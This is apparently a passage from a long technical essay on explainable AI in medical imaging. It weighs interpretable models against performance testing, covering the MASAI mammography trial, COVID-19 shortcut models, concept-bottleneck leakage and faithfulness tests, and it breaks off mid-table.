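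Supporters of readable models often reply with a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. Advocates of testing answer that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, but would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care, which is a different task. They therefore want regulators to approve each model for a stated use, as they do with drugs, and to require a test of that use. This is a good rule, but somebody still had to notice what the network had learned about asthma to see how a hospital might misuse it.

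Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because users of complex medical equipment are expected to understand it well enough to control its failures. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue the opposite, on the grounds that physicians rely on MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how they work, and are still responsible for using them properly. The two examples are compatible, because a radiologist needs to know when a scanner produces misleading images, and this takes some understanding of the machine but much less than a full explanation of how it works.

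### Trusting a reliable process

The philosophers Durán and Jongsma offer a general reason to trust a program that nobody can follow. They first argue that explanations can't provide this reason. Suppose a second program, P, explains the black box A, perhaps with a heat map or a decision tree. A doctor may believe that P's output shows how A works, but needs some reason to think so. If P is also too complicated to follow, the doctor has the same problem with P as with A.

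Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". A doctor may trust a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version, which they take from earlier work by Durán and Formanek, is a comparison:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the process is unreliable and was right by luck).

The inequality doesn't show how to recognise a reliable process, so Durán and Jongsma list four indicators:

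- verification and validation, which compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- a record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgements of specialists who evaluate and approve the system

On this view, a neuropathologist's approval of a brain tumour model is one piece of evidence that the model is reliable, to be weighed with the rest, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

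Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency. In their abstract, they say computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. The two statements contradict each other as written. Their examples fit the first statement better, and they leave the relation between transparency and reliability for future work.

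Durán and Jongsma's argument about P is strongest against a separate program that explains another. In a strict concept bottleneck, it applies to the network that scores the concepts, but not to a simple formula that turns those scores into a diagnosis. A clinician has to trust that network based on how accurate its scores have been on other images. So even a model with built-in concepts depends partly on the kind of trust they describe.

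They also argue that a reliable prediction does not by itself justify a particular treatment. A program may reliably predict that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who trust that prediction may still disagree about whether to give antibiotics immediately or wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

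### Explanations added afterwards and concepts built in

The two best-known medical critiques of explainable AI are narrower than this view. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explanations that a second program computes for a black box. They state that interpretable models, whose formulas people can read, are "not the subject of our main criticism". Ghassemi and colleagues object to requiring explanations of individual predictions from complicated systems.

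Babic and colleagues accept Rudin's point that a second program built to explain a black box can only approximate it. They say such a program gives users "ersatz understanding", because users feel that they understand the black box when they don't. The explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation even when experts can see no reason for the difference. When something goes wrong, an inaccurate explanation can mislead investigators. Babic and Cohen extend the case to law in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2024), arguing that current methods often fail the conditions that explainability should meet before it becomes a moral or legal requirement.

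This critique applies directly to MedCBR, in which a language model explains a diagnosis that a classifier has already made. It is less clear whether the critique applies to ConceptM3oE, because its concepts are built in but their ranking is an approximation calculated afterwards, without a second trained program.

Babic and colleagues object that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning altogether. That is too strong, because concept bottleneck models still use a deep network to find the concepts. They make an exception to their own view for programs that decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. There they would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because patients are owed a fair procedure with known rules. For a network that detects irregular heartbeats, they would put accuracy first.

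According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues object that explanations may help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single case, because the user usually can't tell whether one explanation makes sense and relies on intuition instead. Cinà and colleagues accept this for heat maps but think the objection is weaker for patient records, where an entry such as "glucose" has a clear meaning. Developers of concept-based models hope to give images the same advantage, but they succeed only if a score labelled "spiculated", for example, responds to spiculation.

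Both groups of critics would put the effort into testing instead. Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users", with clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They noted in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most medical AI through a route in which the maker must show, usually without a trial, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

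### A screening trial with 105,915 women

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of such evidence. Gommers and colleagues published its main results in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned women between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group.

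In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. This is a demanding test because a missed cancer counts against the program even if its output looked sensible at the time.

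HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial had a non-inferiority design, and it found that screening with AI was not worse than screening without it by more than a margin fixed in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference in interval cancers as a reduction that the AI achieved. The counts don't support that claim, because a standard approximation from them gives a 95% confidence interval running from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

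The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is stronger. Radiologists without AI caught 73.8% of the cancers, and epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports a statistically significant difference in favour of AI (p = 0.031). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results, which showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work with AI. These figures imply that the AI group's sensitivity was about 80%. The comparison group had 93 interval cancers, so a sensitivity of 73.8% means that screening found about 262 cancers in that group. An increase of 29% makes 338, which is 80% of the 420 cancers in the AI group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

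A screening programme could learn much more about what would happen to its patients from these results than from a radiologist's approval of 20 explanations. But the results apply to one way of using AI in one country. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes mammography models that learned features of one manufacturer's images and did worse on other equipment. A programme with different machines would therefore need its own evidence. The review supports external validation for every model, including interpretable ones.

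MASAI also didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped radiologists. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends testing whether explanations help by giving two groups of clinicians identical AI predictions, with explanations for only one group, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

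The main objection to relying on performance is that a model can score well by using a shortcut. Early in the pandemic, many researchers published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, and developers often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another. A network could then tell positive from negative by any difference between the collections. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate the problem, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that such a system can learn "to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

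DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, made small variations on it, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. The models did well on X-rays from the sources that had supplied their training data, but worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers then looked for the cause and found that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as arrows on the images.

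Advocates of testing can cite this study in support of their view. The models performed worse at outside hospitals, which revealed the fault before anyone had explained it. A regulator who required external tests would have rejected the models without needing to know about the arrows.

DeGrave and colleagues drew a different lesson. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, Janizek calls for explainable AI techniques "to rigorously audit medical AI systems". The external test showed that something was wrong with the model, but a developer has to know what is wrong to fix it. The critics mostly accept this use of explanations. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers may use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses and improve a system, and Ghassemi and colleagues object to using explanations for single cases, not to using them to audit a model as a whole.

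### A shortcut that every hospital shares

External testing reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well at the new hospital. The arrows were a feature of particular image collections, but other shortcuts come from medical practice that is much the same everywhere. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes models for pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by air in the chest) that learned to detect the chest drain doctors insert to treat it.

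A hypothetical example shows how such a model could pass. Suppose three hospitals each provide 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. At each hospital, 80 of the 100 patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain, and 18 of the 900 without one have a drain for another reason. A model that simply looks for drains has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% at all three hospitals. But at each hospital it misses all 20 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

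A better performance test would expose this model's flaw. Testers could report results separately for patients without drains, in whom its sensitivity is zero, but they would first have to suspect that drains mattered. An explanation could prompt that suspicion. A trial in new patients would expose the flaw even if nobody suspected it, because those patients would have their X-ray before treatment. This is a strong argument for trials like MASAI over tests on stored images, even images from many hospitals.

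Other shortcuts still work in new patients. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for people who are too ill to leave their beds, and the review reports that pneumonia models have learned to recognise portable images. Such a model could remain accurate at every hospital that follows this practice, but it would add little because the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows the patient is very ill. A trial comparing doctors with and without the model might therefore find no benefit, even though the model would score well when tested alone. Its accuracy would also fall if a hospital began using portable machines for everyone, and no one could predict this from its past results.

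*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, notes that a model could remain accurate at a new site while relying on different features there. It recommends testing the explanations at each new site along with the diagnoses.

Built-in concepts don't remove the problem, because the network that scores a concept can also learn a shortcut. If it learned to detect "collapsed lung" from the chest drains used to treat it, a radiologist reviewing a treated patient's X-ray would see a collapsed lung and a score near 1, and would agree. On an untreated patient's X-ray, the radiologist would see a collapsed lung and a score near 0. The radiologist would notice that error, but would notice the wrong diagnosis too, and the concept score alone wouldn't show that the network had relied on drains.

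### Why readable models still need tests

Supporters of explanations generally accept that readable models need performance tests too. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between thoroughly evaluating a model and explaining it a "false dichotomy", and say that thorough evaluation should be the default. They argue for explanations partly because clinical trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, developers can drop the model before starting a trial.

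Error Statistics describes a model that reached patients without proper validation. Researchers at Duke University developed it to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient with breast cancer, and doctors were already using it when others discovered serious errors, including the omission of data that didn't fit. In the post's view, the model wasn't a black box. People could in principle have examined how it worked, but that didn't protect the patients.

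Advocates of testing have to concede in turn that a test result doesn't explain a failure. If a breast cancer model misses more tumours at a new hospital, the cause could be the scanner, the patients or a concept the network scores badly, and each needs a different fix. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem when it hinders efforts to make models work in new settings or to help clinicians make good decisions with them. Performance tests can measure whether both efforts succeed, but a developer whose model fails still has to find out why.

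The choice of evidence also depends on how common the disease is. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare about 175 interval cancers. The brain tumour model's developers had 196 patients from one children's hospital, and no hospital sees enough children with these tumours for a trial as large as MASAI. The developers could still test the model on slides from other hospitals, but the results would be less certain than MASAI's. With so few cases, it matters more to know whether the diagnosis depends on necrosis and cell density or on some feature of one hospital's slides.

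## Does the prediction depend on the concepts the clinician reads?

A brain tumour diagnosis depends on necrosis only if it depends on the model's necrosis score and that score depends on dead tissue in the slide. Either condition can fail without a specialist noticing. The diagnosis may use information hidden in the scores, or the necrosis score may respond to something that merely accompanies dead tissue, such as a scanner mark. Researchers have mostly studied whether predictions depend on the concept scores, and mostly with photographs and artificial images.

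### How an accurate score can carry the diagnosis

Suppose a breast ultrasound model gives "spiculated" a score of 0.91 for every benign lump with a spiculated margin and 0.97 for every cancer with one. A radiologist reads both scores as "present" and is right both times. Let the final layer compute

logit = 100 × (score − 0.94).

The model gives the benign lump a logit of −3, or a 5% probability of cancer, and the malignant lump +3, or 95%. It uses only the concept score to make the diagnosis, as in a strict bottleneck. But both lumps are spiculated, so spiculation can't distinguish them. The model distinguishes them by the second decimal place of the score, which is an example of leakage.

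Two scores can differ without leakage. If cancers tend to have more obvious spicules, a good model should detect them with more confidence, and scores of 0.97 and 0.91 would accurately reflect that difference. Leakage occurs if the scores differ for a reason unrelated to the margin. A radiologist can't tell from the two numbers which explanation is correct.

Mahinpei and colleagues ran one of the founding experiments in 2021, which *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and it had only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues then removed every 3 and 4 from the data. Neither concept applied to any remaining image, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time.

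In Lockhart and colleagues' version, accuracy was 67% with ordinary scores and 50.5% when they rounded each score to 0 or 1. They also tested the model with the 3s and 4s left in. About a fifth of the digits are then 3s or 4s, which the model can classify from its concepts. It should get half of the others right by chance, for an expected accuracy of 60%. The measured accuracy was 59.6% with rounded scores and 64.2% with ordinary scores.

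The extra accuracy comes from small differences in the first network's scores, which a second network can learn to use. For example, a 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 6 does, so the first network may give the 9 a slightly higher score for "is a 4", even though both scores are close to zero. Margeloiu and colleagues had already found leakage in models whose two parts were trained together. Mahinpei and colleagues found it even when the concept part was trained first, without any information about the final task.

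Rounding the scores removes most of this information, but it also removes any real uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one class consisted of cases where the concept was impossible to determine. Accuracy was 99.7% with ordinary scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. To fix this, they run the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, round each result, and average the rounded results. This raised accuracy on that dataset to 95.2%, while accuracy on the digits without 3s and 4s stayed at chance.

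Mahinpei and colleagues found that even concept scores rounded to yes or no can leak a little information about the diagnosis. If a model wrongly marks "spiculated" as absent more often on benign lumps than on cancers, its mistakes help predict the diagnosis. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, which a model could use to encode information beyond what the concepts mean.

### Putting a number on leakage

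Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores add about the diagnosis once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the diagnosis, c the true concepts, ĉ the model's scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. Estimating the leakage requires training two classifiers, one that predicts the diagnosis from the true concepts alone and one that also uses the scores. The estimate is the difference between their errors, measured on a logarithmic scale.

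In the breast example, suppose every lump is spiculated and half are cancers. The true concept then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a lump is cancer. A classifier that also sees the scores and gives the right answer a 95% probability leaves about 0.07 bits, so the estimated leakage is 0.93 bits. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell as expected, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although true leakage cannot be.

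*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) uses decision trees to find where leakage occurs, which an average over all patients doesn't show. The method first trains a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. Where the tree can't divide a group of cases further, the method gives it the model's probabilities for the concepts already used on that branch. If the tree can now divide the group, the probabilities contain information that the yes-or-no concepts don't. In the breast example, the tree would stop at "spiculated: yes" and then split that group at a probability of 0.94. The method identifies the patients whose diagnoses are affected, but it can't separate leakage from genuine uncertainty either.

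Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show why accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. They trained pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy on artificial datasets, then replaced every concept score with the true value. The last column of the table shows how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a final layer trained on the true concepts. Each cell gives the less leaky model first.

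| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up numerical data | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 13.9 points |
| Coloured 3D shapes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67.4 points |

In the last row, both models already had essentially every concept right, so the "corrections" only changed scores such as 0.97 to 1. These small changes reduced the leakier model's accuracy by two-thirds. An expert who reviewed the two models' concepts and answers would have had no reason to prefer either.

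Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing each score with the true concept it stands for:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

If knowing whether a lump is spiculated removes 20% of the uncertainty about cancer, but knowing the model's spiculation score removes 50%, the leakage is the difference, 0.3. A second measure detects scores that contain too much information about one another, such as a necrosis score that also encodes mitotic activity.

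They compared the first measure with the shortfall after correction on eight datasets. One was a medical dataset of skin lesion images with 18 concepts and a benign or malignant label. The correlation was 0.49 on that dataset and ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 on the others. So the measure is useful for comparing models, but it is least informative on the medical dataset.

The researchers also found that models leak when training gives concept accuracy too little weight or when the model uses more numbers than it needs to represent each concept. A major cause is an incomplete concept list. On the skin lesions, a final layer trained on the true concepts was 99.9% accurate with the full list and 84.0% accurate after the researchers removed a large share of it. Across datasets, models trained on shortened lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons.

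A fourth cause of leakage is a final layer that is simpler than the true relation between findings and diagnosis. If the layer is a simple weighted sum and the true relation is more complicated, training pushes the missing complexity into the scores. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons of this kind. This is awkward for supporters of readable models, since a formula that a clinician can work through on paper may be readable only because the exact values of the scores contain the complicated part.

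Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first train a classifier on the true concepts alone, the baseline that was missing for ConceptM3oE. If no version is accurate enough and developers can't get more annotated concepts, the researchers would conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

### What a bottleneck fails to keep out

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Training penalises a model if its internal value for "spiculated" fails to predict spiculation, but not if that value also contains other information. They add a second penalty that, for a yes-or-no concept, pulls the internal value towards +3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. All spiculated lumps then get nearly the same value, which leaves little room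 for a difference like 0.91 against 0.97.

To test it, they withheld some known features from the concept lists of five image collections. They then measured how much the models' internal values reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one that has the strongest version of the penalty.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, with penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, with penalty |
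|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the ordinary bottleneck was almost perfect at a task that its listed concepts could barely support. The penalty removed all of the hidden information, and most of the accuracy was lost too. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty removed hardly any of the hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues say the lost accuracy shouldn't be viewed negatively, because the model relies less on information outside the concepts. That is reasonable for a study of interpretability, but a hospital would have to weigh that benefit against missed diagnoses.

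The paper's title is too strong. On Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck kept out much of the information about the hidden features, but not all of it. It still removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about them, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network without concepts.

### Concepts that mean nothing

Leakage can go so far that the concept names no longer matter. Take a network that describes each image with two numbers, a and b, and define two "concepts" at random:

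u = a + 2b and v = 3a − b.

A final layer can recover the original a and b from u and v, since a = (u + 2v) / 7 and b = (3u − v) / 7. It can then diagnose as well as the original network, even if someone labels u "spiculated" and v "hypoechoic".

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on models that add a concept layer to an existing network. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose as they added random concepts. Published methods with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. The result comes from post hoc models, whose concept layers are often very large, so it applies less directly to a model with ten concepts and one score for each.

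The researchers' most useful test used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes, where the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes is known. They swapped each model's learned final layer for one that applied this rule to the same concept scores, and compared the two.

| How the concept layer was trained | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned final layer | Accuracy, correct rule |
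|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels from the CLIP model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from the Grounding DINO model | 85% | 100% | 4% |

A learned final layer can compensate for concepts that don't match their names. If "striped" responds to red, the layer learns to treat it as red. The correct rule fails because it uses each concept as named. In the bottom row, the rule's accuracy is 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing, even though concept accuracy is 85%. Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions, often failed to find the concepts. Since most concepts are absent from any one image, a model can still reach high concept accuracy by marking them absent.

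The second row shows that random labelling mistakes did little harm because they averaged out in training, but consistent mistakes don't average out. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever an image contains water. The brain tumour model faces the same risk because GPT-4 supplied its morphology labels. Occasional misreadings of a pathology report might average out, although 199 slides is a small number for that. If GPT-4 consistently graded one kind of wording too high, the model would learn that error as part of the concept.

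The paper calls a concept layer "faithful" if its scores match the true concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently, since a model that diagnoses from a wrong score and reports that score accurately is faithful in their sense. But the swap would be a valuable test in medicine wherever a guideline supplies the correct rule. The paper also proposes a check that needs no concept labels for the new task. A developer trains a classifier to distinguish the images used to teach the concepts from those used for the diagnosis. The more easily the classifier tells them apart, the less the concept scores can be trusted. On the artificial shapes, this measure correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9.

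### The case for tolerating leakage

Some researchers don't want to eliminate leakage, because it can supply useful evidence missing from the concept list. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. They warn that a clinician can't supervise a decision that rests on hidden information. But if the biopsy image contains traces of spread, a model that detects them may recommend better treatment.

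Marcou and colleagues summarise a 2026 defence by Espinosa Zarlenga that distinguishes benign from harmful leakage. Leakage is benign if it adds useful information while corrections to the concepts still work. Developers can train for this by replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones during training and penalising any wrong answer that follows. Marcou and colleagues include such a penalty in their own model. They tested the model after cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the animal concepts from 85 to 9, and report that it was more accurate than competing designs and that corrections still worked.

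The disagreement is partly about whether responding to corrections is enough to show that a prediction depends on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues describe how a concept embedding model could respond well for the wrong reason. Suppose the network learns to store information about the diagnosis in whichever of a concept's two lists, "present" or "absent", is correct for the patient. A radiologist who corrects "spiculated" from 0.1 to 1 then selects the list that contains this information. The prediction improves because of the hidden information, not because spicules are present.

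They call this alignment leakage and found it in two of the five datasets they checked, but not in the skin lesion data. It may therefore explain some successful corrections, but it isn't a general explanation for them. Benign leakage may be acceptable to a clinician who corrects the model's scores, but one who only reads the scores still gets an incomplete account of the diagnosis.

### Testing a finished model

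Intervention is the most direct test of whether a diagnosis depends on a concept score. The tester changes one score, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the diagnoses before and after. Repeating this on many patients, including those diagnosed correctly, gives the score's average effect. NeRD's developers intervened only on wrong diagnoses. The tester can then replace all the scores with their true values and check whether accuracy rises.

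Poor results after intervention can have causes other than leakage, although Parisini and colleagues say they always indicate it. The intervention may set concepts to more extreme values than the final layer was trained on, as Bunnell and colleagues suspected of their breast ultrasound model. The recorded "true" concept can also be wrong, since radiologists disagree about some findings. Parisini and colleagues are right that good results don't rule out leakage, as alignment leakage shows.

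Another test removes the concepts that an explanation ranks highest. The tester sets the top concept to a neutral value and compares the resulting change in the diagnosis with the change from removing a random concept. If the top concept matters no more than a random one, the ranking is wrong. But like Afolabi and colleagues' deletions, this test can miss a real influence when findings overlap.

The reverse test keeps only the top few concepts, so it is good at exposing random concept layers, which need many scores to rebuild the original image information. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its model by adding up only the concepts that contribute most to each prediction. With five concepts, the model averaged 71.1% accuracy on four photograph benchmarks, 2.5 points more than the best earlier method. However, limiting the number of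 concepts doesn't prevent leakage within each score, and the breast example with 0.91 and 0.97 needs only one concept.

Rounding does catch that example. Both scores become 1, both logits become 6, and the model gives both lumps a cancer probability of 99.8%. But a fall in accuracy after rounding is ambiguous, because it may occur when rounding discards the uncertainty in the scores or when the final layer was never trained on exact zeros and ones. Retraining the final layer on rounded scores rules out the second explanation.

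For models with a residual path, a tester can use Debot and Marra's method of replacing the path's output with a fixed value. The path's average output over many patients is a better choice than zero, which the final layer may never have received in training. This test measures only the effect of the path it removes, so in ConceptM3oE it would miss any information in the concept embeddings.

All these tests start from the concept scores or the paths around them, so a model can pass every one even if a score responds to the wrong thing. To test for that, a developer can plant a shortcut by adding a small mark to most of the cancer images, training a copy of the model on them, and then moving the mark to benign images. If the diagnosis changes but the concept scores don't, the model is using the mark through some route other than the visible scores. If the "spiculated" score rises along with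 the diagnosis, that score is responding to the mark. The test shows what this kind of model can learn, but not what the hospital's own copy has learned from unplanted marks.

### Where a concept score comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues raised this second question in 2021, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They applied heat-map-style methods to trained models and found that the highlighted areas did not correspond to anything meaningful about the concepts. A model might name a bird's wing colour correctly while the map highlighted something other than the wing. They were looking for locality, which means that a concept score should depend on the part of the image where the concept is.

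Heat maps are uncertain evidence for this, because some barely change when the model changes. A more direct method is to alter parts of the image and see how the concept scores change. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) does this with photographs of the retina, for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels. It fits a simpler model to the resulting changes and finds that reliability varies by concept and by the system that produces the scores. For the better of two systems, the simpler model explained about 85% of the variation, which measures how well it imitates the system's behaviour, not whether that behaviour is medically sound.

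In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) prove a limit on what a model can use. Their model estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant from six concepts that radiologists rate on CT scans, including spiculation, margin and texture. Its final layer is a simple formula that receives only the six scores. They used 764 nodules from 348 patients and tested 15 trained copies of the model.

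The model cuts each image into 64 patches, and a learned gate closes about two-thirds of them. Closing a patch does not by itself exclude it, because information from a patch can travel through the network by five routes. The network is a Mamba, a type that reads patches in sequence. Parveen and Zia prove that blocking the step size, the quantity that researchers usually assume controls which patches count, is neither necessary nor sufficient to exclude a patch. Excluding it depends on blocking an earlier operation that mixes neighbouring patches, and on giving closed patches no weight when the model computes its concept scores.

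They checked the proof by replacing the closed patches with extreme noise or with air. With both conditions met, the concept scores and the diagnosis changed by exactly zero in all 15 copies. When they broke a condition, the largest changes were between 4.1 and 6.7 on the logit scale. A change of 4.1 is enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%. The gated model was as accurate as an ungated version, with an AUROC of 0.843 for both, although the gated model had the help of nodule outlines for half of its training patients.

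This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, but the guarantee holds only for a fixed pattern of open and closed patches. The gate computes that pattern from the image, including the patches it then closes. In an earlier version, the researchers replaced the closed patches with air and ran the gate again. It reopened them all, and the concept scores changed. So a scanner mark in a closed patch can't affect the diagnosis directly, but it could affect which other patches the model uses.

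The guarantee also doesn't explain why the model calls a nodule malignant. Parveen and Zia retrained the model with shuffled concept and diagnosis labels but correct nodule outlines. Its diagnoses fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. But its gate maps had a correlation of 0.993 with those of the properly trained model, about the same as the correlation between two properly trained copies (0.992). A radiologist would presumably approve of both sets of maps because both highlight the nodule, even though one set comes from a model that can't distinguish malignant nodules from benign ones.

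A guarantee about location also does not make the concept scores accurate. Their correlation with the radiologists' ratings was only 0.40, compared with 0.51 for a more conventional network. Intervention, which replaces the scores with the radiologists' ratings, generally helped, but in one of the five data splits it made all three copies of the model worse, in one case lowering the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.856. Parveen and Zia could not determine whether the cause was leakage or an unusual set of ratings. They wrote down pass marks for their tests in advance and report the failures alongside the successes.

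### Asking physicians what changed

A developer can't use a guarantee about patches to identify which feature inside an open patch matters. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who had audited the COVID-19 models, worked with dermatologists on a method that can identify such features. They describe it in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023). They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking harmless lesions.

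The researchers used a generative model to alter each skin image until the classifier's output changed. This produced pairs of similar images in which the classifier scored one as more likely to be melanoma than the other. Dermatologists then compared the images and named the medically meaningful differences. Some were features dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

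The dermatologists were also experts reviewing a model, but unlike the neuropathologist who reviewed the brain tumour model, they saw generated images with changes that had demonstrably altered the classifier's output. They didn't need to understand the network to name those changes and judge which features a classifier ought to use.

The method has its own limitations. If the generative model darkens a lesion and blurs its border at the same time, a physician can't tell from the pair which change affected the classifier's output. The generator may also fail to reproduce a subtle feature that the classifier uses, and a physician may overlook a difference that has no clinical name. Developers can reduce the first problem by changing one named feature at a time and measuring the classifier's output again.

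The same procedure could test a single concept score. A developer of the brain tumour model could generate pairs of slides that differ mainly in their necrosis score and ask a neuropathologist what had changed, without revealing which score differed. If the neuropathologist reported more dead tissue, that would be good evidence that the score measures necrosis. An answer such as "a different shade of stain" would suggest that the score relies on a shortcut, even if it had been right on every slide in the original review.

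## How much can a few reviewers and a few cases show?

One neuropathologist's review of four slides would be weak evidence about the brain tumour model even if specialists could see everything it computed. So few cases can't rule out a high error rate, and a single reviewer's verdict depends partly on how strict that reviewer is.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a specialist reviews the traces for n randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the model's traces are sound, the chance of this result is pⁿ. A model half of whose traces are sound would get a perfect score in a four-case review about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A two-sided 95% confidence interval includes every value of p that gives a perfect score at least a 2.5% chance, so its lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

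| Cases reviewed, all passed | 95% interval for the true pass rate starts at |
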